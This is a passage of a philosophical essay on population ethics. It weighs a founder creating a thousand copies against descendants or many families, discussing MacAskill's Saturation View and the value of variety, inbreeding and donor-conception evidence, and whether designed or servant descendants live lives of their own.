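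Kent argues that value can't jump like this. Suppose one emulation differs from another only because a single pixel in its visual field is briefly the wrong shade, with no later effects. If an exact repeat adds nothing, this emulation can add hardly anything. A defender of unification could partly agree by counting moment by moment, so that a one-second difference adds only one second of experience. But this doesn't resolve the case of the painted walls, which the copies might see every day. Anyone who thinks the walls make little difference to the value of the copies' lives needs a view about what similar experiences are worth, since unification only covers identical ones.

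Copies can also live identically for a while and then diverge. Suppose each copy lives for 80 years, with its 12 points spread evenly over its life. If all thousand have exactly the same first 40 years and then lead different lives, the shared first half counts once under unification, and each of the thousand second halves counts separately. The copies contribute 6 + 6,000 = 6,006 points, which brings the future's total to 6,422.

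A very small event could be enough to make identical copies into different people. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes a man and his replica who are identical just after the copying, until one sees a 0 in an experiment and the other sees a 1. Their memories now differ, which will subtly affect their moods and what they do next, and there are now two people where there was one before the copying.

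Identical twins begin with the same genes, yet nobody thinks they share one life or that their happiness should count only once. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) infers that copies of a mind would also diverge as soon as they began to have different experiences.

To prevent this, the founder would have to control the copies' surroundings as well as their genes and brains. In Kent's thought experiment, each emulation has an exact replica of the same environment, no contact with the outside world, and the same pre-generated string of random numbers for any chance events. A thousand copies living together in a town couldn't have identical experiences, because each would see the others from a different place, so the founder would need to seal every copy in its own identical world. If a good life requires real company, the founder would have to put the same entire community in each world.

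The founder's descendants in the ordinary sense don't raise this problem because they have different parents, bodies and experiences, so Descendants scores 10,416 on both duplication and unification. A thousand clones who grew up in different homes would also count separately. If each had a welfare of 12, their future would score 12,416 on either view, unless lives that are merely similar are also worth less.

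## Is a future of similar people worse than a varied one?

Clones who grow up in different homes might still live very much alike. In a draft paper of April 2026 for Forethought, which came out of joint work with Christian Tarsney, MacAskill argues that this kind of likeness can make a future worse even if everyone in it is happy. The paper compares two worlds of the same enormous size:

- In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and the lives differ widely in personality, interests, accomplishments and even physical form. Some people are slightly better off than others.
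- In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better. Forethought's summary of the paper compares Homogeneity to a song with only one note. But the total, average and critical-level views all favour Homogeneity, because everyone in it is as well off as the best-off person in Variety. Egalitarian views also favour it, because everyone in it is equally well off.

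### The proof that copies win

The result follows from anonymity and a second principle, Pareto. According to Pareto, if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then it is the better outcome. The proof also works for the founder's futures:

1. Start with Descendants, in which a thousand varied people have welfare 10.
2. Raise each of the thousand to 12. The same people exist and nobody loses, so by Pareto this is an improvement.
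3. Compare the result with Copies. Both outcomes have one person at 20, 99 people at 4 and 1,000 people at 12, so by anonymity they are equally good.
4. Copies is therefore better than Descendants.

Anyone who prefers Descendants because of its variety has to reject one of the two principles. Anonymity is the obvious one, because the third step depends only on the thousand people's welfare. But someone who cares about variety will sometimes have to reject Pareto as well. Suppose the founder could persuade the same thousand descendants to all live in exactly the same way, and each would gain 2 points. Pareto implies that this would be an improvement, however much variety the world lost.

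If only welfare levels matter and resources are fixed, the best future repeats whichever life yields the most welfare per unit of resources. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. Digital minds could make such repetition practical, since people could search for the most efficient design and copy it perfectly.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether several very different kinds of life might be tied for best. The total view would then rank a mixture of them no higher or lower than a single kind. Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's replies to critics, pointed out that welfare may depend on real relationships with people unlike oneself. If so, the best thing to copy would be a whole community or an improved version of the Earth, which this reader found much less disturbing.

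### Is variety good in itself?

Perhaps we prefer Variety only because variety is useful. People who live differently try out more ideas, and they learn from one another.

Variety could also protect against moral error. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 60% chance that only contemplative lives have value and a 40% chance that only adventurous ones do, and that a life of the right kind is worth 12. A thousand contemplative lives would have an expected value of 7,200, but a 40% chance of being worth nothing. Five hundred of each would be worth 6,000 for certain. A cautious founder might choose the mixture, but a founder who knew which kind was valuable would have no reason to.

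To set these explanations aside, we can suppose that nobody has anything left to learn and that we know exactly which lives are good. MacAskill still prefers Variety. A commenter on the Forethought post at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, doubts that we can imagine this. In ordinary life sameness leads to boredom, so we count the boredom against Homogeneity even though its welfare figures already include any loss from boredom. This is a serious worry, since nobody has ever seen endless repetition that didn't lower welfare.

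MacAskill gives four arguments for valuing variety in itself. In one, he imagines a moment of love or creative insight so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. This moment never happens, because a different one is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so the world repeats that one almost endlessly instead. He feels this as a tremendous loss.

The feeling has a long history. According to the principle of plenitude, which MacAskill traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not only the best. More recently, as MacAskill notes, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has almost all human values but no dislike of boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience.

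The EA Forum thread also contains a darker version of the thought experiment, in which the choice is between alternating two tortures for the rest of time and using only the slightly milder one. The commenter would choose the milder one and sees no attraction in variety here. This doesn't really count against MacAskill, who leans towards thinking that a variety of torments makes things worse. On that view, alternating would be worse both because it includes the harsher torture and because it adds variety.

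MacAskill's argument from variety within a life is easier to test. If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you probably wouldn't want to spend it all repeating your best experience, even if you would never get bored. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed judging an outcome by asking what you would want if you had to live through all the lives in it. By that test, if you would want variety within your own life, you should want it across people too.

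However, people in different lives don't remember one another's experiences. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MacAskill's replies imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either. The commenter would pick the amazing one every time, just as a film would be as enjoyable on the twentieth viewing if we had forgotten the first nineteen. Another commenter objected that we judge a life as a whole, not just by how many good things it contains. But it isn't obvious that we should judge a world the way we judge a life. Together, these points seem to me to weaken the argument a good deal.

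Some goods also seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* is more valuable than its replicas, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that the same could be true of experiences. The EA Forum commenter who raised the torture case replied with the example of a polar bear that walks a route no bear has walked before, though the walk is like any other in every way that affects welfare. It's hard to care about that kind of novelty, so being first may matter only when somebody achieves or enjoys something by it.

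MacAskill's remaining argument is that valuing variety helps solve several old problems in population ethics at once.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill's theory sorts everything that has welfare into types. A type is a qualitative kind, such as awe at a mountain or the comfort of old friends, and does not depend on how much welfare an experience has. The types form a landscape in which similar types are close together.

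Each happy experience adds intensity to the landscape in proportion to its welfare, both at its own location and at locations within a limited distance. A function φ then turns intensity into value. The function is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and it is bounded, so there is a ceiling that it never passes. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) · φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) · φ(I⁻(s)) ds

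where s is a location in the landscape.

- I⁺(s) is the positive welfare at and around s, with nearby types counting for more than distant ones.
- I⁻(s) is the same for negative welfare.
- C(s) is the greatest amount of value available at s.

MacAskill also gives a toy version in which the landscape is a three-by-three grid. Welfare at least 0.01 above or below zero belongs in one of the eight outer cells. Welfare closer to zero belongs in the centre and affects only that cell. An outer type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type covers four cells and a type in the middle of an edge covers six. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and the value never reaches 1.

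We can place the founder's later people on this grid, leaving out the original hundred and treating each life as belonging to one type.

The thousand copies all go in one edge cell. Their 12,000 points spread over six cells, with 2,000 in each. Since φ(2,000) is 0.9995, the score is 5.997, and it would stay below 6 however many copies were added.

Suppose the descendants divide equally between a corner and the two edge cells next to it. Together they reach every cell except the opposite corner. Four of the eight cells they reach have an intensity of about 1,944 and the other four about 556, so the score is 7.99, just under its limit of 8. In Many Families, the thousand people divide equally among all eight outer types and reach all nine cells.

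| Future | Welfare of the later people | Cells reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 12,000 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Descendants | 10,000 | 8 | 7.99 |
| Many Families | 10,000 | 9 | 8.99 |

Copies drops from first on the total view to last of these three. The copies' extra 2,000 points add little because they fall in cells that are already almost full. Another thousand copies would add only 0.0015, while one person with welfare 10 in a corner the copies don't reach would add 1.43.

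### How many copies is too many?

On that view, one unusual person is worth far more than a thousand happy copies, which is hard to accept. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a similar objection. If nobody had ever tasted anything like an M&M, and a certain kind of perfect bliss were already common enough, giving one person an M&M could do more good than giving that bliss to any number of miserable people.

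MacAskill avoids such results in ordinary cases by assuming that φ is nearly linear until there are an enormous number of near-copies. We can see the effect by changing the toy function to x/(x + K), where K is the intensity at which a cell reaches half its maximum value.

| Future | K = 1 | K = 1,000 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 6.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Descendants | 7.99 | 4.07 | 0.86 |
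| Many Families | 8.99 | 4.58 | 0.89 |

Copies ranks first again once K passes about 2,700. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to the ceiling. If so, the Saturation View implies, as the total view does, that a thousand copies at welfare 12 are better than a thousand varied people at 10. It gives a founder almost no reason to avoid filling an island with copies, although it does give a reason to avoid filling galaxies with them. Anyone who already thinks Copies is worse than Descendants needs a different argument for that judgment.

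### Variety of families or variety of experiences?

The formula has no term for ancestry. Descendants scored less than Many Families only because we put the founder's line in three cells and the other families in eight. If the founder's line took up all eight ways of life, it would also score 8.99. So would a thousand people who began as copies of the founder and then lived in eight different ways.

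Many families could also live alike. If everyone in Many Families belonged to the same edge type, the score would fall to 5.996, slightly below Copies. MacAskill describes how this might happen if each group looks for the best life available and they all find the same one, which makes the world far less varied than any of them would like. The groups might all prefer an agreement to live differently from one another.

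A large family usually includes shy and bold people, musicians and mechanics. MacAskill thinks even a very diverse future of human-inspired lives might cover only a small part of the range of possible lives, because it would contain no alien or artificial forms of life. If so, the difference in variety between one human family and a hundred could be tiny compared with that range.

By default, the view counts experiences rather than whole lives. MacAskill's main reason is that counting whole lives would favour eccentric people over conventional ones. We might have to help the eccentric people even if the conventional people were worse off and would gain more from our help. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, whose identical twin has led a very similar life, asked whether this made the reader worth less than other people. On MacAskill's default assumptions, one near-duplicate among billions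 of people would make almost no difference.

But counting experiences makes it harder to object to copying a single rich life. Another newsletter reader imagined a life that includes friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship and art. In the toy model, a life with equal amounts of all eight outer types would cover the whole grid. A thousand exact copies of that life would score 8.99, as much as Many Families. The copies scored less than 6 earlier only because we assumed that a whole life belongs to one type.

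A finer grid would prevent this. MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would have at least trillions of trillions of cells, far more than any one life could fill. But this reader worried that if the types are fine enough, every lopsided life adds something new, and we end up valuing new permutations instead of how well people live.

### If nobody benefits from the variety

Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. The objection doesn't apply directly to a founder choosing between Copies and Descendants, because different people exist in the two futures. It does apply if the founder could raise the welfare of the same thousand descendants from 10 to 12 by having them all live alike. Someone who wants to keep them varied would then have to explain to each of them why they should be 2 points worse off.

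MacAskill replies that the value of variety concerns the pattern of value in the world, not a benefit to individuals. People who think that art or the natural environment matters in itself also have to reject strict Pareto. He adds that the same complaint could arise within one life. If I choose a varied life, some days will be less than perfect, but those days are not grounds for complaining that I should have repeated my best one.

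*The Reified Referent*, an essay on the EA Forum, supports Thornley's point with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never hear of each other. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal, while in a second world both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person would gain anything by switching worlds. *The Reified Referent* argues that we can call the varied world better only by imagining an onlooker who sees into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

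The essay admits that adding up welfare raises a similar problem, because no one experiences the sum either. It tentatively answers that a sum counts only things somebody feels, while the Saturation View discounts a joy because of a relation nobody feels. A commenter replied that nobody feels the choice to add welfare rather than average it or favour the worst off.

The essay also discusses equality. Suppose the people in the sealed rooms could have welfare levels of 2 and 10, or 6 each. If a pattern can't matter unless someone experiences it, then the equal world isn't better, even though many people think it is. So the argument counts against much more than the value of variety, and people who accept it should be prepared to give up other values too, such as equality.

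### Who decides which lives are similar?

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to a theorist drawing a map of possible experiences. MacAskill acknowledges that the map's types and distances need not describe anything independent, and that we can treat them as structures that produce the verdicts we want. The institute replies that most of the people who could tell us which lives are worth living haven't lived yet. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people learn what a good life is through "experiments in living". On this account, a founder who settles on one template has very likely chosen it too early.

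This is a strong version of the claim that variety is useful. It gives the founder a reason to avoid making copies even if sameness is not bad in itself. It would not apply in a world where people had nothing left to discover, but Cosmos Institute doubts that anyone could know they lived in such a world.

How the map is drawn matters most for the Repugnant Conclusion. One argument for that conclusion involves adding people and then equalising everyone's welfare, but MacAskill accepts the equalising step only if the world stays as varied as before. In the toy model, a population with welfare below 0.01 can't stay as varied, because it can light only the centre cell. Its score therefore stays below 1, however many people it contains.

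A commenter on the EA Forum called this an ad hoc patch, because drab lives might come in as many forms as happy ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't exist in barely pleasant versions. He also thinks we may draw the map to fit our considered judgements, including that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

But somebody still has to choose where "barely pleasant" ends. The 200,000 people in the founder's crowd, at welfare 0.1, are above the toy model's threshold. If they were divided equally among the eight outer types, they would score 8.995, slightly more than Many Families. Lives whose great joys and great pains almost cancel out are another difficulty, because they can be as varied as we like. MacAskill accepts that an enormous number of such lives could be better than a utopia, and doesn't find this repugnant.

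Kent encountered the problem of measuring similarity in 2017. A theory that measures how different two lives are could imply that some group of living people, because they are too alike, matters less than an equally large group chosen at random. Kent's example is the song "Little Boxes", in which doctors, lawyers and business executives all look just the same.

Kent suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely different, and warns that other measures could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise a disfavoured group. His suggestion might protect everyone alive now, but it may not work for a vast population. If a million small regions cover every possible life, at least two of any million and one people must fall in the same region and so have similar lives.

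Ordinary judgements of sameness are no simpler. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, reprinted a summary of a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky on this point. We want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, but not with breathing or thinking, and changing the colour of the pixels shouldn't make it count as a new game. Most people could sort these cases easily, but nobody has written down the rule they use.

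### Why should value have a ceiling?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why φ needs a ceiling. A logarithm also gives diminishing returns, but it never stops rising. If we replace φ(x) with ln(1 + x) in the toy model, Many Families still scores higher than a thousand copies, by about 62.5 to 45.6. But about 17,000 copies would score higher than Many Families, which no number of copies could do if φ had a ceiling.

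The ceiling also prevents fanaticism, which is preferring a minuscule chance of an astronomically good outcome to a guarantee of a very good one. MacAskill describes how the total view leads to fanaticism. It seems reasonable to give up a guaranteed good future for a 99.9% chance of one with ten times as much welfare. But after 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything at all is about 2 in 10²². On the Saturation View, the trades eventually stop being worthwhile, because we could get ten times the welfare only by adding near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance, and these would add too little value to justify the risk.

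A ceiling can also make people very cautious. In the toy model with K at 1, Descendants has a value of 7.99 and no world can reach 9. If losing a gamble would leave an empty future, a founder who maximises expected value should refuse any gamble with less than about an 89% chance of success, however large the prize. The reader thought a new happy person would be good no matter how many similar people there were. MacAskill answers that there are only so many kinds of valuable experience to bring about. That explains why extra copies should matter less and less, but it gives weaker support for a limit on the total value they can add.

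### Lives on other planets

Tarsney and Thomas call a theory separable if adding the same people to two outcomes never changes which is better. The Saturation View can't be separable, because whether a life adds variety depends on who else exists.

In the toy model, people on a distant planet can reverse the ranking of the founder's futures. Suppose the copies are in the middle of the top row, and a distant population with the same total welfare is in the middle of the bottom row. The copies light the top two rows and the distant people light the bottom two. The Copies future then scores 8.996 and Many Families scores 8.995, so the founder should make copies, because people the founder's descendants will never meet already supply the variety.

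MacAskill considers the Saturation View's dependence on the ancient Egyptians much less troubling than the average view's. On the Saturation View, the Egyptians affect the value of creating new people only if those people would be very like them. If two populations are entirely dissimilar, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. And if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer something new.

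A commenter on the EA Forum wasn't reassured. The Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, so someone who rejects the total view because of it can't dismiss other objections for involving enormous numbers. We also can't find out what experiences people have beyond the observable universe. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every cell might already be full, in which case nothing anyone did would make the world better or worse.

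MacAskill accepts that this may be the world we live in. One could respond by measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely small quantities. Another happy life would then always add something, even if infinitely little. This would be enough to rank two worlds that otherwise had the same score, but it wouldn't give the founder's thousand lives anything like the importance they seem to have.

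### Repeated suffering

Like the variable-value views, the Saturation View makes repeated suffering count for less. Suppose there are no happy people yet and the founder has made a thousand copies at welfare −12, all in one edge cell. Their score is −5.997. A second thousand would lower it by only 0.0015, while one person at welfare 0.01 would raise it by almost 0.01. In the toy model, adding a thousand miserable people and one barely happy one therefore makes this world better.

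MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers problems of this kind the strongest argument against the view. A higher K would limit the problem to worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies, but wouldn't remove it. A commenter on LessWrong worried that if farm animals' experiences are more alike than ours, the view might count suffering on factory farms for less than most people who care about animals think it should.

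MacAskill could instead let suffering add up without limit and apply the ceiling only to happiness. But in the toy model, a single person at −10 would then outweigh all the good that could ever exist, which is worth less than 9 in total. With a higher ceiling, it would take more miserable people to outweigh all possible good, but some finite number would always be enough. Fanaticism would also return, because we would have to give up a near-certain utopia to avoid a tiny chance of great enough suffering.

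MacAskill replies that every theory that limits how bad things can get and requires maximising expected value has a similar problem, in which added suffering can count for very little. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or choose an option that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion miserable lives hardly count, so any such theory implies that you should take the option.

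## How well would the founder's descendants live?

The running example gives each of the founder's thousand descendants a welfare of 10. If their average welfare is *w* instead, Descendants has a total of 416 + 1,000 × *w*. On the total view, it beats Monument, which has a total of 496, if *w* is above 0.08. It beats Many Families, which has a total of 10,800, only if *w* is above 10.384.

The threshold for beating Monument depends on the theory. It rises to 5.08 on the critical-level view if the critical level is 5, and to 11.02 on the average view if 10,000 past people had an average welfare of 11. The threshold for beating Many Families is 10.384 on the total, average and critical-level views, because the two futures have the same number of people.

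So on the total view, the descendants' existence would be better than shrines even if they lived far worse than the table assumes. But anyone who prefers Descendants to Many Families on grounds of welfare has to think the founder's descendants would live about 4% better than the children in Many Families. This leaves aside any value variety has in itself.

### Inbreeding in a closed line

In a closed line, most of the possible partners for the founder's children are their half-siblings. Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, F, which is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same copy in one ancestor.

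The founder has two copies of each gene and gives one to each child. Two half-siblings get the same copy half the time. If they have a child together, each passes on the founder's copy, rather than their other parent's, half the time. The grandchild's F is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

F doesn't rise much after that if the line is large. If the founder has *k* partners who contribute equally, and later generations mate at random, F settles at about 1/8 + 1/(8*k*). That is 0.1375 with ten partners and 0.25 with one, the same as for children of full siblings. A small line also loses some genes by chance, which raises F by about 0.004 per generation if each generation has a hundred people.

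Inbreeding does harm mainly through recessive variants, which cause disease only in someone with two copies. Suppose the founder is healthy but carries one such variant. Half of the founder's children carry it too, so in a quarter of the couples they form, both partners are carriers. A quarter of those couples' children get two copies, so one in sixteen of the founder's grandchildren, or about 6%, has the disease. If the founder carries two unrelated variants of this kind, about 12% of the grandchildren have at least one of the diseases.

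Yengo, Wray and Visscher (2019), in *Extreme inbreeding in a European ancestry sample from the contemporary UK population*, looked for such effects among about 456,000 volunteers in a British health study. They found 125 people whose DNA suggested that their parents were close relatives. The average F in this group was about 0.17. Compared with people with almost no inbreeding, the 125 scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on a test of lung function and 0.58 lower on a reasoning test, and were 0.42 standard deviations shorter. They also had fewer children, 1.54 on average against 1.78, which might matter most to a founder who wants a lasting line.

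The losses seem to grow in proportion to F. At an F of 1/8 they would be about three quarters as large, or 0.49, 0.43 and 0.31 standard deviations. These may be underestimates, since people with severe disabilities rarely volunteer for health studies. But 14.5% of the 125 had been adopted, compared with 1.5% of the comparison group, so some of the difference may come from difficult childhoods.

In *Influence of autozygosity on common disease risk across the phenotypic spectrum* (2023), Malawsky, van Walree and colleagues separated the effects of genes from those of upbringing by comparing people whose parents were all related to about the same degree, mostly as first cousins. F still varies among these people because the stretches of DNA each child inherits are random. F was associated with twelve of 61 common diseases. For type 2 diabetes, the odds were 1.39 times as high at an F of 1/16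 as at zero. If the relationship holds at 1/8, the odds would be about 1.9 times as high as at zero.

Children of related parents are more likely to die young. *Genetic and reproductive consequences of consanguineous marriage in Bangladesh* found that children of double first cousins had 1.45 times the odds of dying before the age of five that children of unrelated parents had. Double first cousins share all four grandparents, so their children have an F of 1/8. *Mortality, morbidity and educational outcomes in children of consanguineous parents* followed 13,727 children in Bradford, England, and found that first cousins' children had 2.81 times the odds of dying by age ten, although their F is only half as high. The ratio is probably larger in Bradford because few British children die of causes unrelated to their parents' kinship.

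To calculate the founder's total, we need the absolute number of extra early deaths. *Consanguinity and reproductive health among Arabs* cites a study of over 600,000 pregnancies and births in several countries, in which death before reproductive age was 4.4 percentage points more common among first cousins' children. Doubling this for an F of 1/8 gives about 88 extra early deaths per thousand. If each of those lives has a welfare of 0 instead of 10, the descendants' average falls to 9.12. Descendants still beats Monument easily, but its shortfall against Many Families grows from 384 to 1,264 points. These figures don't count any illness among the survivors.

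The founder could prevent some of the harm from inbreeding by screening embryos. Bringing in unrelated partners in every generation would work better, but the line would no longer be closed. Cloning avoids the problem altogether, because a clone has the same pairs of genes as the founder, who survived to adulthood with them.

### A mutation in a sperm donor

Some mutations do harm with a single copy, so they can harm a founder's children without any inbreeding. EBU's *Donor 7069* (December 2025), a report by a group of European public broadcasters, describes a Danish sperm donor with such a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally protects against tumours. According to the report, 67 clinics in 14 countries received his sperm between 2006 and 2023, and at least 197 children resulted. He was healthy and had passed every medical test. The mutation was in up to 20% of his sperm cells and nowhere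 else in his body, so ordinary genetic screening would have missed it.

Children who inherit the mutation have up to a 90% chance of developing cancer during their lives (Euronews, 2025). By the time of that report, doctors had found the mutation in 23 of the first 67 children they knew of, and ten had cancer. About a third of the children therefore had the mutation, which is more than the share of affected sperm would suggest, perhaps because doctors learned of sick children first. In Spain, three of the 25 children tested (12%) had it.

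B.T.'s *Styrelse ser risiko for fejl i sager om sygdomme hos sæddonorer* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, reported that the count had risen to 210 or more by September 2026 and gave the share of affected sperm as 11 to 19%. That would mean between 23 and 40 children with the mutation. Several have died. Requena (2026), in *La historia de Julie, sobreviviente de cáncer tras heredar la mutación genética*, described one who has survived two cancers.

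By then the sperm bank also faced a police complaint for selling the sperm of 81 donors to more Danish families than the rules allow. In October 2026 the Danish regulator admitted it had not carried out the on-site inspections the law requires after such cases, according to B.T.'s *Styrelse erkender mangelfuld kontrol med sædbanker* (2026). The health minister has asked for a full account by the end of January 2027. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reported that another Danish donor, with a probably harmful variant in a gene that helps strengthen blood vessels, had 53 children in Belgium alone.

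On average, mutations like the one in TP53 would affect no larger a share of people in a future with one founder than in a future with many. *ESHRE position paper* (Frith, Tassot and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from Europe's main society of fertility specialists, points out that the number of children per donor doesn't affect how common genetic diseases are in the population. Suppose 1% of people have a hidden mutation that they pass on to a fifth of their children. If one founder has a thousand children, there is a 1% chance that 200 of them are affected, which is two on average. The average is also two if the thousand children come from a hundred founders.

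Concentrating descent in one founder widens the spread of possible outcomes, which is worse if the aim is to avoid disasters but makes no difference if the aim is only to maximize expected welfare. Recessive variants are an exception because they cause disease in a closed line that they wouldn't cause in a mixed population.

Spacing out the births also matters if people can learn from early cases. The Danish donor began donating in 2005, and the sperm bank confirmed the mutation only in 2023. Frith and colleagues note that using a donor's sperm over a longer period gives doctors time to notice a problem and stop. A founder who created all thousand descendants at once would have no such warning. Which mutations clones inherit depends on the cells they are grown from. A thousand clones grown from the Danish donor's skin cells would presumably be free of his mutation, but any flaw in those cells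 would be in every clone.

### Growing up with hundreds of half-siblings

The donor's children are also among the few people alive who know what it is like to have hundreds of half-siblings. Researchers have studied donor-conceived people for some time but have little evidence so far about very large sibling groups.

For *Adolescents Conceived through Donor Insemination in Mother‐Headed Families*, Persaud, Freeman and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 people aged 12 to 19 about contacting others with the same donor. The interviewees had wanted to satisfy their curiosity and extend their families. Some described the contact as nothing special, and others as a unique experience that had become part of who they were. *Sociological Accounts of Donor Siblings’ Experiences* describes donor siblings as an invisible and potentially quite large group who share deep questions about the roots of their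 identity. In *‘I have to remind myself that everyone’s search is different’*, Zadeh, Jones and Jadva (2024) report that 67% of the adults they studied had found a donor relative or been found by one, with mixed experiences.

Very large groups of donor siblings seem to be harder to live with. In a review of the research, Frith and colleagues report that contact between donor siblings is often rewarding, but that discovering a large network can be overwhelming and distressing. Some people said they felt "mass-produced". Others worried about unknowingly dating a half-sibling, or found it stressful that new siblings kept turning up with no clear end. Frith and colleagues describe the evidence of harm as limited, and recommend an EU-wide limit of 50 families per donor, later lowered to 15 or fewer.

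The ethicist Guido Pennings objects that such limits restrict would-be parents' choices without proof that large groups harm anyone. Frith and Kirkman‐Brown (2026), in *The Case for Limiting the Number of Offspring per Gamete Donor*, reply that nobody has shown that large groups are harmless either, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to create them.

Both sides are discussing a choice like the one between Descendants and Many Families. With a limit, somebody else with a different donor would probably exist in place of a popular donor's 200th child, so the limit doesn't give that child a smaller family. Feeling mass-produced is very unlikely to make a life not worth living, so it doesn't support Monument. But if it makes the average descendant's life even a tenth of a point worse, that is another 100 points in favour of Many Families.

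Much of this may not apply to the founder's descendants, because much of the distress comes from surprise and they would know about their ancestry from the start. *Perspectives on sperm donor anonymity*, a Belgian survey, found that people who learned of their donor conception in early childhood felt much more positive about it than those who learned later. In the same survey, 61.6% had at some point felt different from their peers because of how they were conceived, which would be very unlikely in a community where everyone has the same ancestor.

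The founder's children would be worse off than donor-conceived people in other ways. Donor-conceived children usually grow up with parents who wanted them in particular, and the founder's thousand children might not. Some donor-conceived people are afraid of having a child with a half-sibling, which the founder's children would have to do to continue a closed line.

### Would their lives be their own?

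A healthy descendant with loving parents could still have a life that somebody else planned. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A six-year-old can't choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the child's right to do so later by closing off the options now. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling at fourteen, which would leave the children prepared for little besides Amish life.

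A founder who trains every descendant for a single role clearly violates what Feinberg calls a child's right to an open future, but merely having a great many descendants does not violate it. It is harder to say how open a future has to be, since all parents close off some options. A child who spends ten years on the violin won't also become a gymnast, and parents who refuse to encourage anything leave a child with fewer real choices. Feinberg's right makes most sense as a right to a reasonable range of options, including the option of leaving.

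A more specific worry about copies is that they would live in the shadow of the original, as the bioethicist Søren Holm argued about clones in *A Life in the Shadow* (1998). Many people believe that genes determine how a life goes. Holm didn't, but he argued that this belief would lead a clone's family to keep interpreting the child in light of the original's life. If the original was a gifted pianist who drank, they would buy a piano and watch the child around alcohol.

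Identical twins are an imperfect counterexample. They share their genes and nobody thinks their lives aren't their own, but they are the same age, so neither can look at the other to see how their own life will supposedly turn out. A closer comparison is the child of a famous parent, who may suffer from expectations but usually has a life worth living. One could also reply that the remedy for a false belief about genes is to correct it. This reply is weaker in the founder's case, because someone who pays for a thousand copies of themselves probably cares a lot about resemblance and will look for it.

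A thousand clones might even help one another. Each could see hundreds of people with the same genes doing different things, which is good evidence that a clone need not repeat the original's life. The identical copies in the running example never get this evidence, because their experiences are kept the same. The control this requires threatens an open future much more than the shared genes do.

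In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection, about parents who choose their children's genes. Adolescents can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, but they can't do the same with a genetic design. Habermas thought that people designed by their parents might be unable to see their lives as their own or to see themselves as their designers' equals.

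The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and that early upbringing, such as learning a first language, is often just as irreversible. Habermas answers that ordinary genes don't reflect anyone else's intentions. This is a real difference, but it is less clear that it lowers anyone's welfare. A descendant with a designed talent for music can still refuse to play, and if they enjoy playing, it seems odd to say their enjoyment is worth less because an ancestor hoped for it. The objection works better as a complaint about inequality between the founder and the descendants, which the welfare figures don't include.

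### Descendants who want to serve

A founder might avoid all these complaints by designing descendants who wouldn't make them. Suppose the thousand descendants want nothing more than to serve the founder, and are delighted when they do. How good are their lives?

According to hedonism, the descendants' lives are as good as they feel, so a delighted servant may have a better life than a restless free person. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the servants also do very well, at least while the founder is alive. But most of the descendants may live after the founder's death, and someone who wants only to please a dead person can never know whether that wish has been fulfilled. A founder who cared about the descendants would therefore have to give them something else to want.

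If welfare also depends on things like autonomy, knowledge and friendship between equals, the servants lack some of what makes a life good, however happy they are. We can't settle the matter by asking whether they would still approve of their lives if they knew how the founder had designed them, because the founder can design that approval too. The test is good for people who have merely got used to a bad situation, since they often change their minds once they learn of an alternative.

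Many people would pity the servants even so. Some of that pity may come from imagining ourselves in their place, with a wish for independence that they don't have. But we also pity someone who is happy only because of a brain injury, without supposing that they secretly mind. This suggests that pity for the servants isn't just a mistake, and that contentment isn't all that matters.

Suppose servitude halves the value of each descendant's life, so a life that would otherwise be worth 10 is worth 5. Descendants would then have a total value of 5,416, about half that of Many Families and more than ten times that of Monument. Servitude would have to remove over 99% of the value of a happy life to make Descendants worse than Monument. Someone can believe it is wrong to create willing servants without believing that servitude removes that much value.

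### What kind of person would the founder be?

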